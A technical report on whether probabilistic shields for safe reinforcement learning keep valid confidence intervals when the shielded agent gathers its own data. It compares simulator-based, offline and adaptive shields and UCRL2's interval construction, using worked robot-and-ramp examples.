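# Are a shield's confidence intervals still valid when the shielded agent collects the data?

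## What a shield needs from its estimated transition probabilities

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions in an environment earn more reward. Some errors can cause serious damage, such as when a robot falls down a stairwell or a drone hits a building. A shield restricts the agent to actions that are safe enough according to a model of the environment, both during and after learning. Early shields ruled out all safety violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) only required violations to be improbable, because banning all risk can hamper exploration and sometimes leaves the agent no acceptable behaviour.

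A shield's safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a drawback, because a shield gives no protection against a state that the model wrongly marks as harmless. A probabilistic shield's model must also include the probability of each outcome of an action. In most applications nobody knows these probabilities, so people usually estimate them from data and put a confidence interval around each estimate. The standard intervals were derived for planned experiments, in which the number of observations is fixed in advance. An agent that learns under a shield follows no such plan, so each system needs to be checked to see whether the intervals, and the safety guarantee that depends on them, still hold.

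### A robot and a ramp

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each state-action pair (a state and an action available in it). "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run from the initial state until the task ends or time runs out. A safety specification separates acceptable runs from violations. In the simplest case, it is a set of unsafe states that the agent should never enter, or should not enter within h steps.

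Suppose a warehouse robot starts each episode at a loading bay and has to bring a part to a workbench by either a detour or a shortcut. The detour is slow but always gets the robot there. The shortcut crosses an oily ramp, where the robot slips into a stairwell, the unsafe state, with probability p. Otherwise it reaches the workbench early and earns a larger reward, so an agent trained only to maximize reward may well come to prefer the shortcut. The shield has a risk limit, λ, which is the largest probability of violating the specification that it permits. If λ is 0.2 and the designers know p, the shield only has to allow the shortcut when p is at most 0.2 and block it otherwise.

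### From counts to an interval

Now suppose p is unknown. The robot has crossed the ramp 100 times and slipped 10 times. The visit count, usually written N(s,a), is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, so N(bay, shortcut) is 100. The estimate of p is 10/100, or 0.10, but the true value could easily be higher.

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how much higher. It bounds the chance that a sum of independent, bounded random variables strays far from its expected value. In the two-sided form on MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* page, a sum of n variables lies t or more away from its expectation with probability at most 2 exp(−2t²/Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²), where the i-th variable lies between aᵢ and bᵢ. Score a slip as 1 and a safe crossing as 0. Each range is then 1, the sum in the denominator is n, and an error of t in the number of slips is an error of ε = t/n in their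 frequency. The bound becomes 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the failure probability that the designers are willing to accept, and solving for ε gives the interval

estimate ± √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For the robot, with n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the interval extends √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) = √(3.689/200) ≈ 0.136 on either side of the estimate of 0.1. After cutting off negative values, it runs from 0 to 0.236. So 10 slips in 100 crossings are compatible with a slip probability above the limit of 0.2, and a cautious shield blocks the shortcut. Halving the interval's width takes four times the data, but if the robot kept slipping at the same rate, the upper end would drop below 0.2 after about 185 crossings.

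The calculation needs two assumptions.

- **Independent draws.** Every crossing must be a fresh draw from the same distribution. The Markov property is the usual justification. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, cut recorded runs into single transitions and treat each as a separate experiment, as does *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024). If the floor gets oilier during the month, the assumption fails.
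- **A sample size fixed in advance.** The 95% describes the procedure "cross 100 times, then compute the interval". It does not describe a procedure that looks at the results after every crossing and picks a moment to stop.

An interval with this second restriction is a fixed-sample interval. Hoeffding's is one, and so is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution. Confidence sequences, by contrast, hold at every sample size at once. Papers on shielding usually write the formula with N(s,a) in place of the inequality's n. This replaces a number chosen beforehand with one that depends on the agent's behaviour.

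### From intervals to a worst-case risk

A realistic model has many uncertain transitions. An interval MDP gives each of them an interval instead of a single probability, so it represents every MDP whose probabilities fit inside the intervals. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds one from a fixed dataset as the first step towards a shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) does the same with data that the agent gathers as it learns. Both methods assume that the designers know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. Some such assumption is unavoidable when the specification covers an unlimited future, because a finite sample cannot rule out a very rare transition (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues,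 2026, *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*).

The shield needs all of its intervals to contain the true transition probabilities at the same time. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of missing, whether or not the misses are independent. If a model has m uncertain transitions and each interval has a failure probability of δ/m, then all m intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The intervals widen only modestly because their width depends on δ through a logarithm. For example, dividing a total δ of 0.05 among 1,000 transitions increases the half-width at 100 visits from 0.136 to 0.230.

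Worst-case value iteration turns the intervals into a risk. It works backwards from the end of the horizon. Write W₀(s) = 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if it is not. Then, for each further step,

Wₖ₊₁(s) = minₐ max_q Σ q(s′) Wₖ(s′) for every safe state s,

while unsafe states keep the value 1. The maximum runs over all distributions q that fit inside the intervals for the pair (s,a), and the minimum runs over the available actions. After h rounds, W is the smallest violation probability within h steps that the agent can secure if every unknown probability takes its least favourable value.

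The inner maximum is easy to compute with the sorting procedure in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024). Suppose the ramp had three outcomes: the stairwell, with risk 1 and interval [0.05, 0.15]; a slippery ledge, with worst-case risk 0.5 and interval [0.10, 0.30]; and the workbench, with risk 0 and interval [0.60, 0.80]. The procedure first gives every outcome the lower end of its interval, which uses 0.75 of the probability. It then assigns the remaining 0.25, starting with the most dangerous outcome. Adding 0.10 to the stairwell brings it to its upper end of 0.15. The other 0.15 is added to the ledge, which ends at 0.25, and the workbench stays at 0.60. The worst-case risk is 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.275. Using the upper end for both dangerous outcomes would give 0.30, but that would leave only 0.55 for the workbench, which is below its interval.

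For each action, the shield computes this worst case for the coming step, assumes the safest available behaviour afterwards, and compares the result with λ. In the original example, the shortcut scores 0.236 and the detour 0, so with λ = 0.2 the shield allows only the detour. Brorholt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. Their robust shield uses the 30% and blocks the action. They also test an optimistic shield, which uses the 10% and allows it. The optimistic shield leaves more room for exploration, but the true risk can exceed the value it calculates.

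**If every interval contains the true probability, the worst-case risk from the robust calculation is at least as large as the true risk.** The proof is by induction on the number of steps. At step 0 the two risks are equal. Suppose that after k steps the worst-case risk is at least the true risk in every state. The true distribution for any state-action pair is among the candidates q, so the maximum over q is at least the value under the true distribution, and taking the minimum over actions preserves the inequality. Chance enters only through the condition that every interval contains the true probability, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the intervals are valid. If they are not valid, the calculation still produces a number, but without this guarantee.

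Specifications without a time limit also pose a numerical problem. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) note in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that value iteration started from zero and stopped early gives a lower bound on the risk, but safety requires an upper bound. Their method uses algorithms that compute an upper bound.

The shield compares λ with the risk from the present state onwards, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible after this action. The agent need not do so, and its risk over the whole episode can then exceed λ. Imagine four ramps in one episode, each with a true slip probability of 0.10 and a detour beside it. With λ = 0.2 and p known exactly, the shield allows every crossing, yet a robot that crosses all four ramps has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, of slipping. Better intervals would not prevent this, since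 p is already exact. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can keep the risk of the whole episode within the limit for every policy without restricting some safe policies. One remedy is to carry a risk budget through the episode, so that risk taken early reduces what remains for later. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) do this for models with uncertain probabilities in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that every policy their shield admits stays within the limit on the true MDP, provided that the learned model contains it, so the guarantee still depends on correct intervals.

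### The failure probability and the risk limit

The failure probability δ and the risk limit λ are both small probabilities of something going wrong, but δ concerns whether the model is right, while λ concerns what happens in an episode if it is. Kueffner and colleagues use the standard terms, epistemic uncertainty for lack of knowledge and aleatory uncertainty for the randomness of the process itself. In their example, 400 heads in 1,000 tosses suggest that a coin's bias lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. More tosses would narrow that range, but the next toss would still be random.

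Suppose the ramp's true slip probability is 0.12 and λ is 0.2. A shield is correct to allow the shortcut, even though a robot that always takes it will end about 120 of 1,000 episodes in the stairwell. Now suppose the true probability is 0.30 and λ is 0.25, but by an unlikely chance the first 100 crossings produced only 10 slips. The interval's upper end is 0.236, which is below λ, so the shield allows the shortcut. If the model stays as it is, about 300 of the next 1,000 episodes will end in the stairwell, because the one unrepresentative sample affects every later episode. If the true probability were instead below the interval, the shield would be needlessly strict but not unsafe.

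Papers on shielding use δ for different quantities. Jansen and colleagues use it for the threshold at which their shield blocks an action. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, δ is the confidence level, so a high value is reassuring. Brorholt and colleagues use δ for the failure probability, as this report does, and θ for the risk limit.

### Where a learning agent breaks the assumptions

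The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues starts with no data. The agent runs episodes, mostly under the current shield, and adds every transition to the counts. After a set number of episodes (1,000 by default), the algorithm re-estimates the model and computes a new shield. This kind of loop can violate Hoeffding's assumptions in three ways.

- **The policy chooses what to sample.** Visit counts depend on what the agent has learned, and so on earlier outcomes. An extreme case is a robot that gives up the shortcut for good at its first slip. Its final estimate is always one slip divided by N(s,a), which averages about 0.26 when the true slip probability is 0.10.
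- **The data decide when to stop sampling or admit an action.** A shield that admits the shortcut as soon as the upper end of the interval falls below λ tends to do so after a lucky run of safe crossings, which is when the interval is most likely to lie too low.
- **The algorithm recomputes the shield.** Each such resynthesis uses new intervals, and each new set can miss. If every set has a failure probability of 0.05, the union bound over ten sets guarantees only that the chance of at least one miss is no more than 0.5.

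## Shields computed once from data gathered beforehand

Fixed-sample intervals are easiest to justify when the shielded agent does not help gather the data. In two systems from 2026 that work this way, one draws a set number of samples for every state-action pair from a simulator, and the other has only a record of what an earlier policy did. Kueffner and colleagues rank the simulator as the strongest kind of access to an unknown MDP and the record as the weakest. An agent that learns under a shield falls in between, because it chooses its actions but must start each episode from the initial state.

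### A set number of draws for every pair

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their robust shield before the agent starts to learn. They sample the next state for every state-action pair from a simulator, turn the counts into intervals, and compute one shield by worst-case value iteration. The agent then learns using PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies. The simulator only has to reproduce what matters for safety. In their Pacman game, for example, the shield uses only the positions and directions of Pacman and a ghost, not the coins, which leaves 4,624 states.

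Sampling every state-action pair means sampling the dangerous ones too. In a simulator this takes only computing time, although a gridworld with 225 states and five actions needs 22.5 million draws at 20,000 per pair. On a real ramp with a slip probability of 0.10, 100 crossings would cause about ten falls. The guarantee also applies only to the environment the simulator reproduces. If the simulated ramp is less oily than the real one, valid intervals will not make the shield safe.

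The intervals are Clopper–Pearson intervals. Suppose that k of n draws for a pair (s,a) led to the next state s′, and let τ be the failure probability allowed for this one interval. Then

lower end = B⁻¹(τ/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper end = B⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, n − k),

where B⁻¹(x; a, b) is the x-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. The lower end is 0 if k = 0, and the upper end is 1 if k = n.

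*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) explains how the formula follows from the binomial distribution. The upper end is the largest success probability for which the chance of k or fewer successes in n trials is at least τ/2. The lower end is the smallest success probability for which the chance of k or more successes is at least τ/2. Whatever the true value is, the interval contains it with probability at least 1 − τ, and often more.

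For 10 slips in 100 crossings and τ = 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.049 to 0.176. Hoeffding's inequality gave an upper end of 0.236, so with a risk limit of 0.2, changing the formula is enough to make the shield allow the shortcut. The improvement is largest for probabilities near 0 and 1, which suits safety problems because dangerous outcomes are usually rare. After 100 crossings without a slip, the Clopper–Pearson upper end is 0.036 and Hoeffding's is 0.136. The union bound offsets some of this improvement. If the ramp is one of 1,000 uncertain transitions that share a total failure probability of 0.05, the upper end for 10 slips in 100 crossings rises to 0.270, and the shield blocks the shortcut again.

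### When nobody knows which transitions exist

If the transition graph is known, the shield needs intervals only for transitions that exist. Otherwise, any state might follow any other, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues divide the failure probability among all |S|² · |A| possible transitions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the gridworld, this gives 253,125 intervals. The division itself widens the intervals only slightly, because their widths depend on this number only through its logarithm.

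Transitions that never occurred in the data are a harder problem. If no draw led to the stairwell, the confidence interval for the probability of reaching it still runs from 0 to some small positive number. In the worst case, every step then carries a small chance of disaster whatever the robot does. Over an unlimited future, disaster becomes nearly certain, so no shield could meet the risk limit.

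The usual solution is to assume a minimum probability, p_min, for every transition that exists. The designers add up the intervals' lower bounds for all the next states they have seen. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, no other transition can exist unless one of the intervals is wrong. Suppose every simulated trip along the detour ends at the workbench. With τ = 0.05 and p_min = 0.05, it takes 72 such trips to rule out any other outcome. With p_min = 0.01, it takes 368. Setting p_min too high is dangerous because the test can then rule out a rare transition that exists.

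This test can also break the assumption of a fixed sample size. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues advise taking enough samples to pass it, and a designer can calculate a sufficient number beforehand from p_min and the width formula. If the designer instead keeps sampling until the test passes, n depends on the data, and the Clopper–Pearson guarantee no longer applies.

### What the soundness theorem promises

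Theorem 3 of the paper gives the guarantee mentioned in the first section. Every policy that complies with the shield stays within λ in the true environment, provided that the intervals contain all the true transition probabilities that matter for safety. The theorem also requires an upper bound on the worst-case risk from every state, and this bound must be at most λ in the initial state.

The safety guarantee can fail only if at least one of the m intervals misses its true value. Each interval misses with probability at most τ, so all m are correct with probability at least 1 − mτ. If the designers choose τ = 0.05/m, there is at least a 95% chance that the sampling produces a shield under which every compliant policy is safe enough.

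The word "every" makes the result useful for a learning agent. Whether the intervals contain the true probabilities is settled before the agent takes its first action, so the agent can switch policies thousands of times, pursue rewards and visit some states far more than others without affecting it. The agent's behaviour would matter only if its experience were used to update the intervals, which this system does not do. Another theorem bounds the reward that the agent loses by obeying the shield, and the bound tightens as the intervals narrow.

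### Experiments with the robust shield

The experiments use three environments in two variants each. The risk limits differ a great deal.

| Environment | Violation | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | choosing the fast setting more than 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 |
| Media Streaming, alternative | a randomly changing danger level rises above 20 | 0.5 |
| Colour Bomb Gridworld | entering a cell with a bomb | 0.5 |
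| Colour Bomb Gridworld, second specification | hitting a bomb and not starting a two-step stay with a medic within ten steps | 0.01 |
| Pacman | the ghost catches Pacman | 0.05 |
| Pacman Slippery | the same, with one move in ten going astray | 0.5 |

Safety in the first environment depends only on a count of the agent's own choices, so that environment hardly tests the intervals. The other five environments involve chance.

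Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took between 10 and 20,000 samples per pair, set the overall confidence to 0.95, and averaged over three random seeds. They compared their shield, with and without a known graph, against one given the true probabilities and one that uses maximum-likelihood estimates, which are the observed frequencies with no intervals around them.

The maximum-likelihood shield often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, and the paper highlights Pacman as an example. To see why, suppose the ramp's true slip probability is 0.25 and the limit is 0.2. Ten draws contain two slips or fewer with probability 0.53, so a shield that uses the observed frequency opens the ramp more than half the time. The robust shield is instead too cautious. Even after ten crossings without a slip, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is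 0.31, so at this sample size the shield blocks every ramp, including those that meet the limit.

With too few samples, there may be no robust shield. This happened in Pacman Slippery, where the intervals were so wide that no policy could meet the limit in the worst case. When the graph was unknown, the shield also needed enough samples to pass the p_min test. Where robust shields existed, measured safety stayed above the required level, and their rewards rose towards those of the shield with full knowledge as the number of samples increased.

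The measured safety comes from only 15 evaluation episodes. This can expose a gross failure when the limit is 0.5, but it shows very little for the stricter limits. A Pacman policy that gets caught in 10% of episodes, twice the permitted rate, still has a 21% chance of completing all 15 without being caught. Fifteen clean episodes give a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the risk of 0 to 0.22, and 45 clean episodes, counting 15 for each seed, lower the upper end only to 0.08. Showing that a risk is below 0.01 would take 368 clean episodes. A policy exactly at the Pacman limit can also appear unsafe, because it has a 54% chance of at least one violation in 15 episodes, and one violation lowers the measured safety to 0.93, below the required 0.95.

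Three seeds provide even less evidence for the 95% confidence, so the support for that figure comes from the proof. A method whose intervals failed on half of all datasets would still succeed on all three seeds one time in eight.

### A shield from somebody else's records

In offline reinforcement learning, the designers have no simulator to query and must compute a new policy from a fixed dataset, recorded while some baseline policy was running. In one approach, safe policy improvement, they look for a policy that with high probability earns at least about as much reward as the baseline. "Safe" here refers to reward, so the new policy can be as dangerous as the baseline. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a shield to such methods, which restricts both the baseline and the options for improving it.

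Besides the transition graph, the designers must know the unsafe and target states. Each interval is a point estimate with Hoeffding's margin on both sides. The method divides δ equally among all transitions and uses N(s,a), the number of visits to the state-action pair in the dataset, as the sample size. The resulting interval MDP contains the true MDP with probability at least 1 − δ (Corollary 1 of the paper), so with the same probability, every action the shield allows is safe enough in the true environment. As in the four-ramp example, this guarantee covers single actions, not the risk of a whole episode.

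The inequality, however, applies to n independent draws with n fixed, and the dataset does not consist of such draws. Galesloot and colleagues define the dataset as a finite number of trajectories and then treat N(s,a) as a known sample size. They do not assume that the counts were fixed in advance or are independent of the outcomes, and they give no argument that works without these assumptions. They state the safety theorem "conditioned on a dataset", but once the dataset is given, the intervals either contain the true probabilities or they do not. The 1 − δ can only describe many repetitions of the data collection, and the counts would vary between repetitions. Even under a policy that never learns, the counts depend on where earlier transitions led.

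Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) give a repair for offline data in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They split the trajectories into two halves and use the visits to a state in one half to compute a lower bound that almost certainly holds for the number of visits in the other half. They then pick that many transitions at random from the other half and discard the rest. The sample size comes from separate data, so it carries almost no information about the outcomes in the sample.

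The method discards a large share of a small dataset. If a state has N visits at a given time step in the first half, the method keeps N − 10√(N ln(HS/δ)) transitions, where H is the length of an episode and S the number of states. With 50 states, 100 steps and δ = 0.1, it keeps nothing until N exceeds about 1,080. Li and colleagues wanted to prove how the amount of data needed grows with the size of the problem, and large constants don't affect that result. But in practice, they would leave too little data to build a shield from a small dataset.

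Separately, Hoeffding's inequality limits the distance between the true probability and the observed frequency, but the implementation centres its intervals on the mode of a Dirichlet distribution. This amounts to adding between one and nine imaginary observations of every possible outcome, depending on the benchmark. With four imaginary slips and four imaginary safe crossings, 9 real slips in 10 crossings give an estimate of 0.72 instead of 0.90. The shift shrinks as data accumulate, and it may seldom matter at low counts because the union bound makes the intervals so wide there. Still, the stated 1 − δ does not follow from the inequality unless the designers centre the intervals on the observed frequencies or widen them by the size of the shift.

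### What the offline experiments measured

Galesloot and colleagues tested two improvement methods with and without the shield on four benchmarks, the largest of which was a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. They set δ to 0.1 and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The shielded versions did better than the unshielded ones on small datasets, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, and performed about equally well on large ones. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice between holes, the shielded methods almost never produced a policy with a negative score.

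These scores are rewards, so a negative score shows that a policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state, but a positive score does not show that its risk is within the limit. The paper also does not report how often the intervals contained the true probabilities. Measuring this over the 1,000 repetitions on known benchmarks would have been a good test of Corollary 1.

The formal guarantee probably contributes little to the gains on small datasets. One benchmark uses random MDPs with 50 states, four actions and four outcomes per action, or 800 transitions. After four visits to a state-action pair, the margin is 1.10, so the interval covers everything from 0 to 1. The margin falls to 0.2, the benchmark's risk limit, after about 121 visits. When no action in a state meets the limit, the shield allows the one that comes closest and any others within a small tolerance of it. The agent can then always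 act, but the safety theorem does not apply there because it assumes that an acceptable action always exists. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cannot be built if the initial state fails the limit.

More data can even lower the score of the shielded baseline. The risk limit stays the same while the intervals shrink, so the shield gradually allows actions it used to block, and some of them earn less.

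### Conditions for a valid one-off shield

The simulator-based shield can rely on fixed-sample intervals because its procedure meets three conditions:

- The designers choose the number of draws for each pair before they see any outcomes.
- They compute the intervals once, and the shield uses those intervals.
- The data do not come from an agent acting under the shield, so the shield has no influence on what gets sampled.

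The offline shield meets the second and third conditions but not the first.

A user can easily break the conditions without noticing. Suppose a user takes 100 draws per pair, finds the resulting shield too strict, draws 100 more and rebuilds it. Each set of intervals is valid for its own sample size, but the user's decision to continue depends on the results. If the ramp's true slip probability is 0.25 and the limit is 0.2, every shield that opens the shortcut is mistaken, so a user who keeps rebuilding until the shortcut opens can only end up with a mistaken shield. Taking fresh samples each time does not help, because each attempt is another chance to draw an unrepresentative sample.

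Kueffner and colleagues cite an existing analysis in which repeated sampling with Clopper–Pearson intervals does not achieve the promised confidence for some parameters. They found no program using Hoeffding's wider intervals that failed reliably. A user who expects to need a second attempt can plan for two builds and give each half of δ. At 100 draws and δ = 0.05, this widens Hoeffding's margin from 0.136 to 0.148.

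## UCRL2: valid intervals when a learner chooses what to visit

Exploration researchers faced the problem of policy-dependent visit counts before probabilistic shields existed. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) solved it for UCRL2, an algorithm that learns to collect reward in an unknown MDP. UCRL2 keeps a confidence set around each estimated transition distribution and computes its policy from these sets, and that policy determines which sets get more data. The algorithm has no shield or risk limit, so it isolates the problem of policy-dependent sampling.

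### Outcomes written on a tape

We can imagine that every state-action pair has a long tape of next states, each drawn independently from that pair's distribution before the agent starts. When the agent takes action a in state s for the n-th time, it moves to the n-th state on the tape for (s,a).

The agent cannot tell this arrangement from the original environment, because every complete history has the same probability in both. The history so far depends only on entries the agent has already read and on any random numbers its policy uses. The next entry is independent of both, so it has the distribution of (s,a) whatever the history. By the Markov property, the next outcome in the original environment has the same distribution, so the probabilities match at every step.

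So the n-th outcome, if the agent gets that far, is a fresh draw from the same distribution. A robot might cross the ramp only on days when its last crossing went well, or only after ten trips along the detour, but each crossing still ends in a slip with probability 0.10. A shield doesn't change this, because it is part of the rule that picks actions. Even if an algorithm recomputes the shield from the data, the shield can depend only on entries that the agent has already read.

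The argument fails if the agent can see ahead on the tape. Suppose the robot's camera shows fresh oil on the ramp, but the model's states don't include the oil. A policy that uses the camera can skip the crossings most likely to end badly, and the remaining crossings will make the ramp look safer than it is.

The reasoning resembles an old principle about gambling, that choosing which tosses of a coin to bet on does not change the odds. Richard von Mises is usually credited with first demonstrating this mathematically. J. L. Doob's *Stochastic Processes* (1953) treats gambling systems in its chapter on martingales, according to Bingham's *Doob* (2005). Billingsley's *Statistical Methods in Markov Chains* (1961) surveys the corresponding statistical problem of inferring transition probabilities from a single uninterrupted run of a Markov chain. The number of visits to each state is random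 even though a Markov chain has no actions to choose between.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, prove a version for learning agents. Take any particular sequence of m outcomes for a pair (s,a). The probability that the agent visits the pair m times and sees exactly this sequence is a product of two factors for each visit:

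- the probability that the visit happens at all, given the earlier outcomes;
- the probability of the listed outcome, given that the visit happens.

By the Markov property, the factors for the outcomes are the same as for independent draws. The factors for the visits are at most 1, so leaving them out can only increase the product. The agent is therefore no more likely to see the sequence than someone who makes m independent draws. Summing over all misleading sequences of length m shows that the agent is no more likely to end up with a misleading sample of that length.

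### What goes wrong with the visit count

The problem comes from treating N(s,a) as if it were fixed in advance. Suppose the robot has to push open a stiff door. Each push works with probability 0.10 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, and the robot keeps pushing until it gets through. If an episode contains n pushes, only the last one worked, so the observed success frequency is exactly 1/n.

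If N was 20, the record must therefore be 19 failures followed by a success. If 20 pushes had been planned in advance, the probability of exactly one success would be only 0.27, and that success could come at any point. Given the count, the pushes are no longer independent draws with a success probability of 0.10, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

The 95% Hoeffding interval for this record is 1/n ± 1.358/√n. After 204 or more pushes, its upper end is below the true value of 0.10, so the failure probability given such a count is 1 instead of 0.05. But the door resists 203 pushes in a row with probability only 0.9²⁰³, or about 5 in 10 billion. With fewer than 204 pushes the interval always contains 0.10, so this is also the overall failure probability, far below the permitted 5%.

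The narrower Clopper–Pearson interval misses the true success probability when the door takes 54 or more pushes, so its overall failure probability is 0.004. For a single episode of this kind, it keeps its 95% coverage whatever the door's true success probability, because it lies too low only if the number of pushes is among the highest 2.5% of what the door produces, and too high only if the number is among the lowest 2.5%.

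The estimate is badly biased. It averages about 0.26, as it does for the robot that gives up the shortcut after its first slip, because each record is a run of one outcome that ends when the other occurs. So an estimate can be far off on average, and its interval can miss the true value every time at certain counts, while overall coverage still holds.

Strehl and Littman illustrate the problem with a chain of three states. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads with equal probability back to state 1 or to state 3, where the agent stays permanently. The agent reaches ten visits to state 2 only if it goes back to state 1 after each of the first nine, which happens in one run out of 512. After ten visits, the estimated probability of going back is therefore either 0.9 or 1, although the true value is 0.5.

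These examples are mild because the misleading counts are also rare. A policy that stops sampling when the estimate is favorable can make the intervals much less reliable, so a general guarantee has to cover every count the agent might end up with.

### A bound for every possible count

Jaksch and colleagues bound the L1 distance between the estimated and true next-state distributions. This distance is the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference between the estimated and true probabilities. If the estimated probabilities for the ramp are 0.10 for the stairwell and 0.90 for the workbench, and the true ones are 0.15 and 0.85, the distance is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. The maximum distance is 2, which occurs when the two distributions have no outcome in common.

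The bound on this distance, which they take from Weissman and colleagues, follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which the estimate overstates the probability of any set of states. For one such set, the one-sided inequality says that n draws overstate its probability by ε/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nε²/2). With S states there are 2^S − 2 sets to check, leaving out the empty set and the set of all states, for which no error is possible. The union bound then gives

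P( ‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−nε²/2),

where p̂ is the vector of observed frequencies after n draws and p is the true distribution.

The rest of the proof divides up the failure probability, with A for the number of actions and t for the current time step:

1. For one pair, one count n and one time t, choose ε so that the right-hand side is at most δ/(20SAt⁷).
2. Before step t, the agent can have visited the pair at most t − 1 times. Adding up the failure probabilities for all counts from 1 to t − 1 gives less than δ/(20SAt⁶). A pair without visits needs no share, because its set contains every distribution.
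3. Adding up over all SA pairs gives less than δ/(20t⁶). The confidence intervals for the rewards add at most δ/(60t⁶), which makes δ/(15t⁶) in total.
4. The sum of 1/t⁶ over all t is about 1.017. The probability that any set fails at any time is therefore less than 0.07δ.

The second step deals with the random number of visits, N. After N visits, the agent's estimate is the average of the first N entries on the tape. If that estimate is misleading, at least one of the averages over the first 1, 2, …, t − 1 entries is misleading. Each of these averages has a fixed sample size, so the ordinary bound applies to it, and the proof doesn't need the distribution of the outcomes given N.

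Solving for ε gives √( (2/n) ln(2^S · 20SAt⁷/δ) ). Jaksch and colleagues round this up to a simpler expression. UCRL2's confidence set for a pair contains every distribution p̃ with

‖p̃(·|s,a) − p̂(·|s,a)‖₁ ≤ √( 14 S ln(2At/δ) / max{1, N(s,a)} ).

For the mean reward, which lies between 0 and 1, the margin on either side of the observed average is √( 7 ln(2SAt/δ) / (2 max{1, N(s,a)}) ). A shield would need only the transition sets.

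Conditioning on the visit count is an easy mistake to make. In another step of the same paper, Jaksch and colleagues state that the rewards are independent given the visit counts, and they apply Hoeffding's inequality on that basis. This independence does not hold in general, because UCRL2 tends to drop actions that have given low rewards, so a high count is evidence of good early rewards. The regret bound still holds, because a martingale form of Hoeffding's inequality gives the same result without conditioning on the counts.

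### The cost on the ramp

Because UCRL2's confidence sets hold at every time step simultaneously, they remain valid however the agent picks its actions, whenever it stops, and however often an algorithm recomputes something from them. A shield built from them would therefore avoid all three ways a learning agent can violate Hoeffding's assumptions, but their width is a problem.

Take the robot's world as having three states (bay, workbench and stairwell) and two actions, with δ = 0.05 and a risk limit of 0.2. If the robot keeps slipping on 10% of its crossings, the number of crossings before the shield can open the shortcut depends heavily on the interval:

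| Interval for the slip probability | Crossings needed |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one sample size fixed in advance | 185 |
| Hoeffding, valid at every count up to 1,000 | 530 |
| UCRL2's L1 set before the rounding | about 3,330 |
| UCRL2's L1 set as stated | about 14,700 |

An L1 distance of d can add at most d/2 to the probability of a slip, so both L1 rows require a radius of 0.2. Both rows are also calculated for the most favourable case, in which every time step is a crossing. After 100 crossings the stated radius is at least 1.94, so the set excludes almost nothing.

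Covering every count up to 1,000 multiplies the required data by less than three. The rest of the increase comes from covering all state-action pairs, all later times and every set of next states, and from constants that Jaksch and colleagues chose to keep a proof short. A shield designer can keep the union bound over counts and drop these other sources of increase.

Visit counts are also random in the offline shield of Galesloot and colleagues, so the same repair could apply there. In a dataset of 10,000 transitions, no pair has more than 10,000 visits, so dividing each interval's failure probability by 10,000 covers every possible count. On their benchmark with 800 uncertain transitions, the number of visits needed for a margin of 0.2 would rise from about 121 to about 236. This requires far less data than splitting the dataset, as Li and colleagues do. The designers would still have to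 correct the shifted centres of the intervals.

UCRL2's construction is still in use. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a version for K episodes of H steps each, with an L1 radius of 4√( S ln(SAHK/δ) / max{1, n} ). The total number of steps, HK, replaces the current time t, so the designer must know the length of training in advance. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) builds on UCRL2 with bounds that also use the observed variance, which can make them much narrower for rare outcomes once there are enough data.

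### Recomputing when a count doubles

UCRL2 works in phases, which Jaksch and colleagues call episodes although the environment never resets. At the start of each phase, the algorithm updates all its estimates and confidence sets and computes a policy. It follows this policy until the agent has visited some pair as often during the phase as in all earlier phases together. If a pair has no visits from earlier phases, a single visit to it ends the phase.

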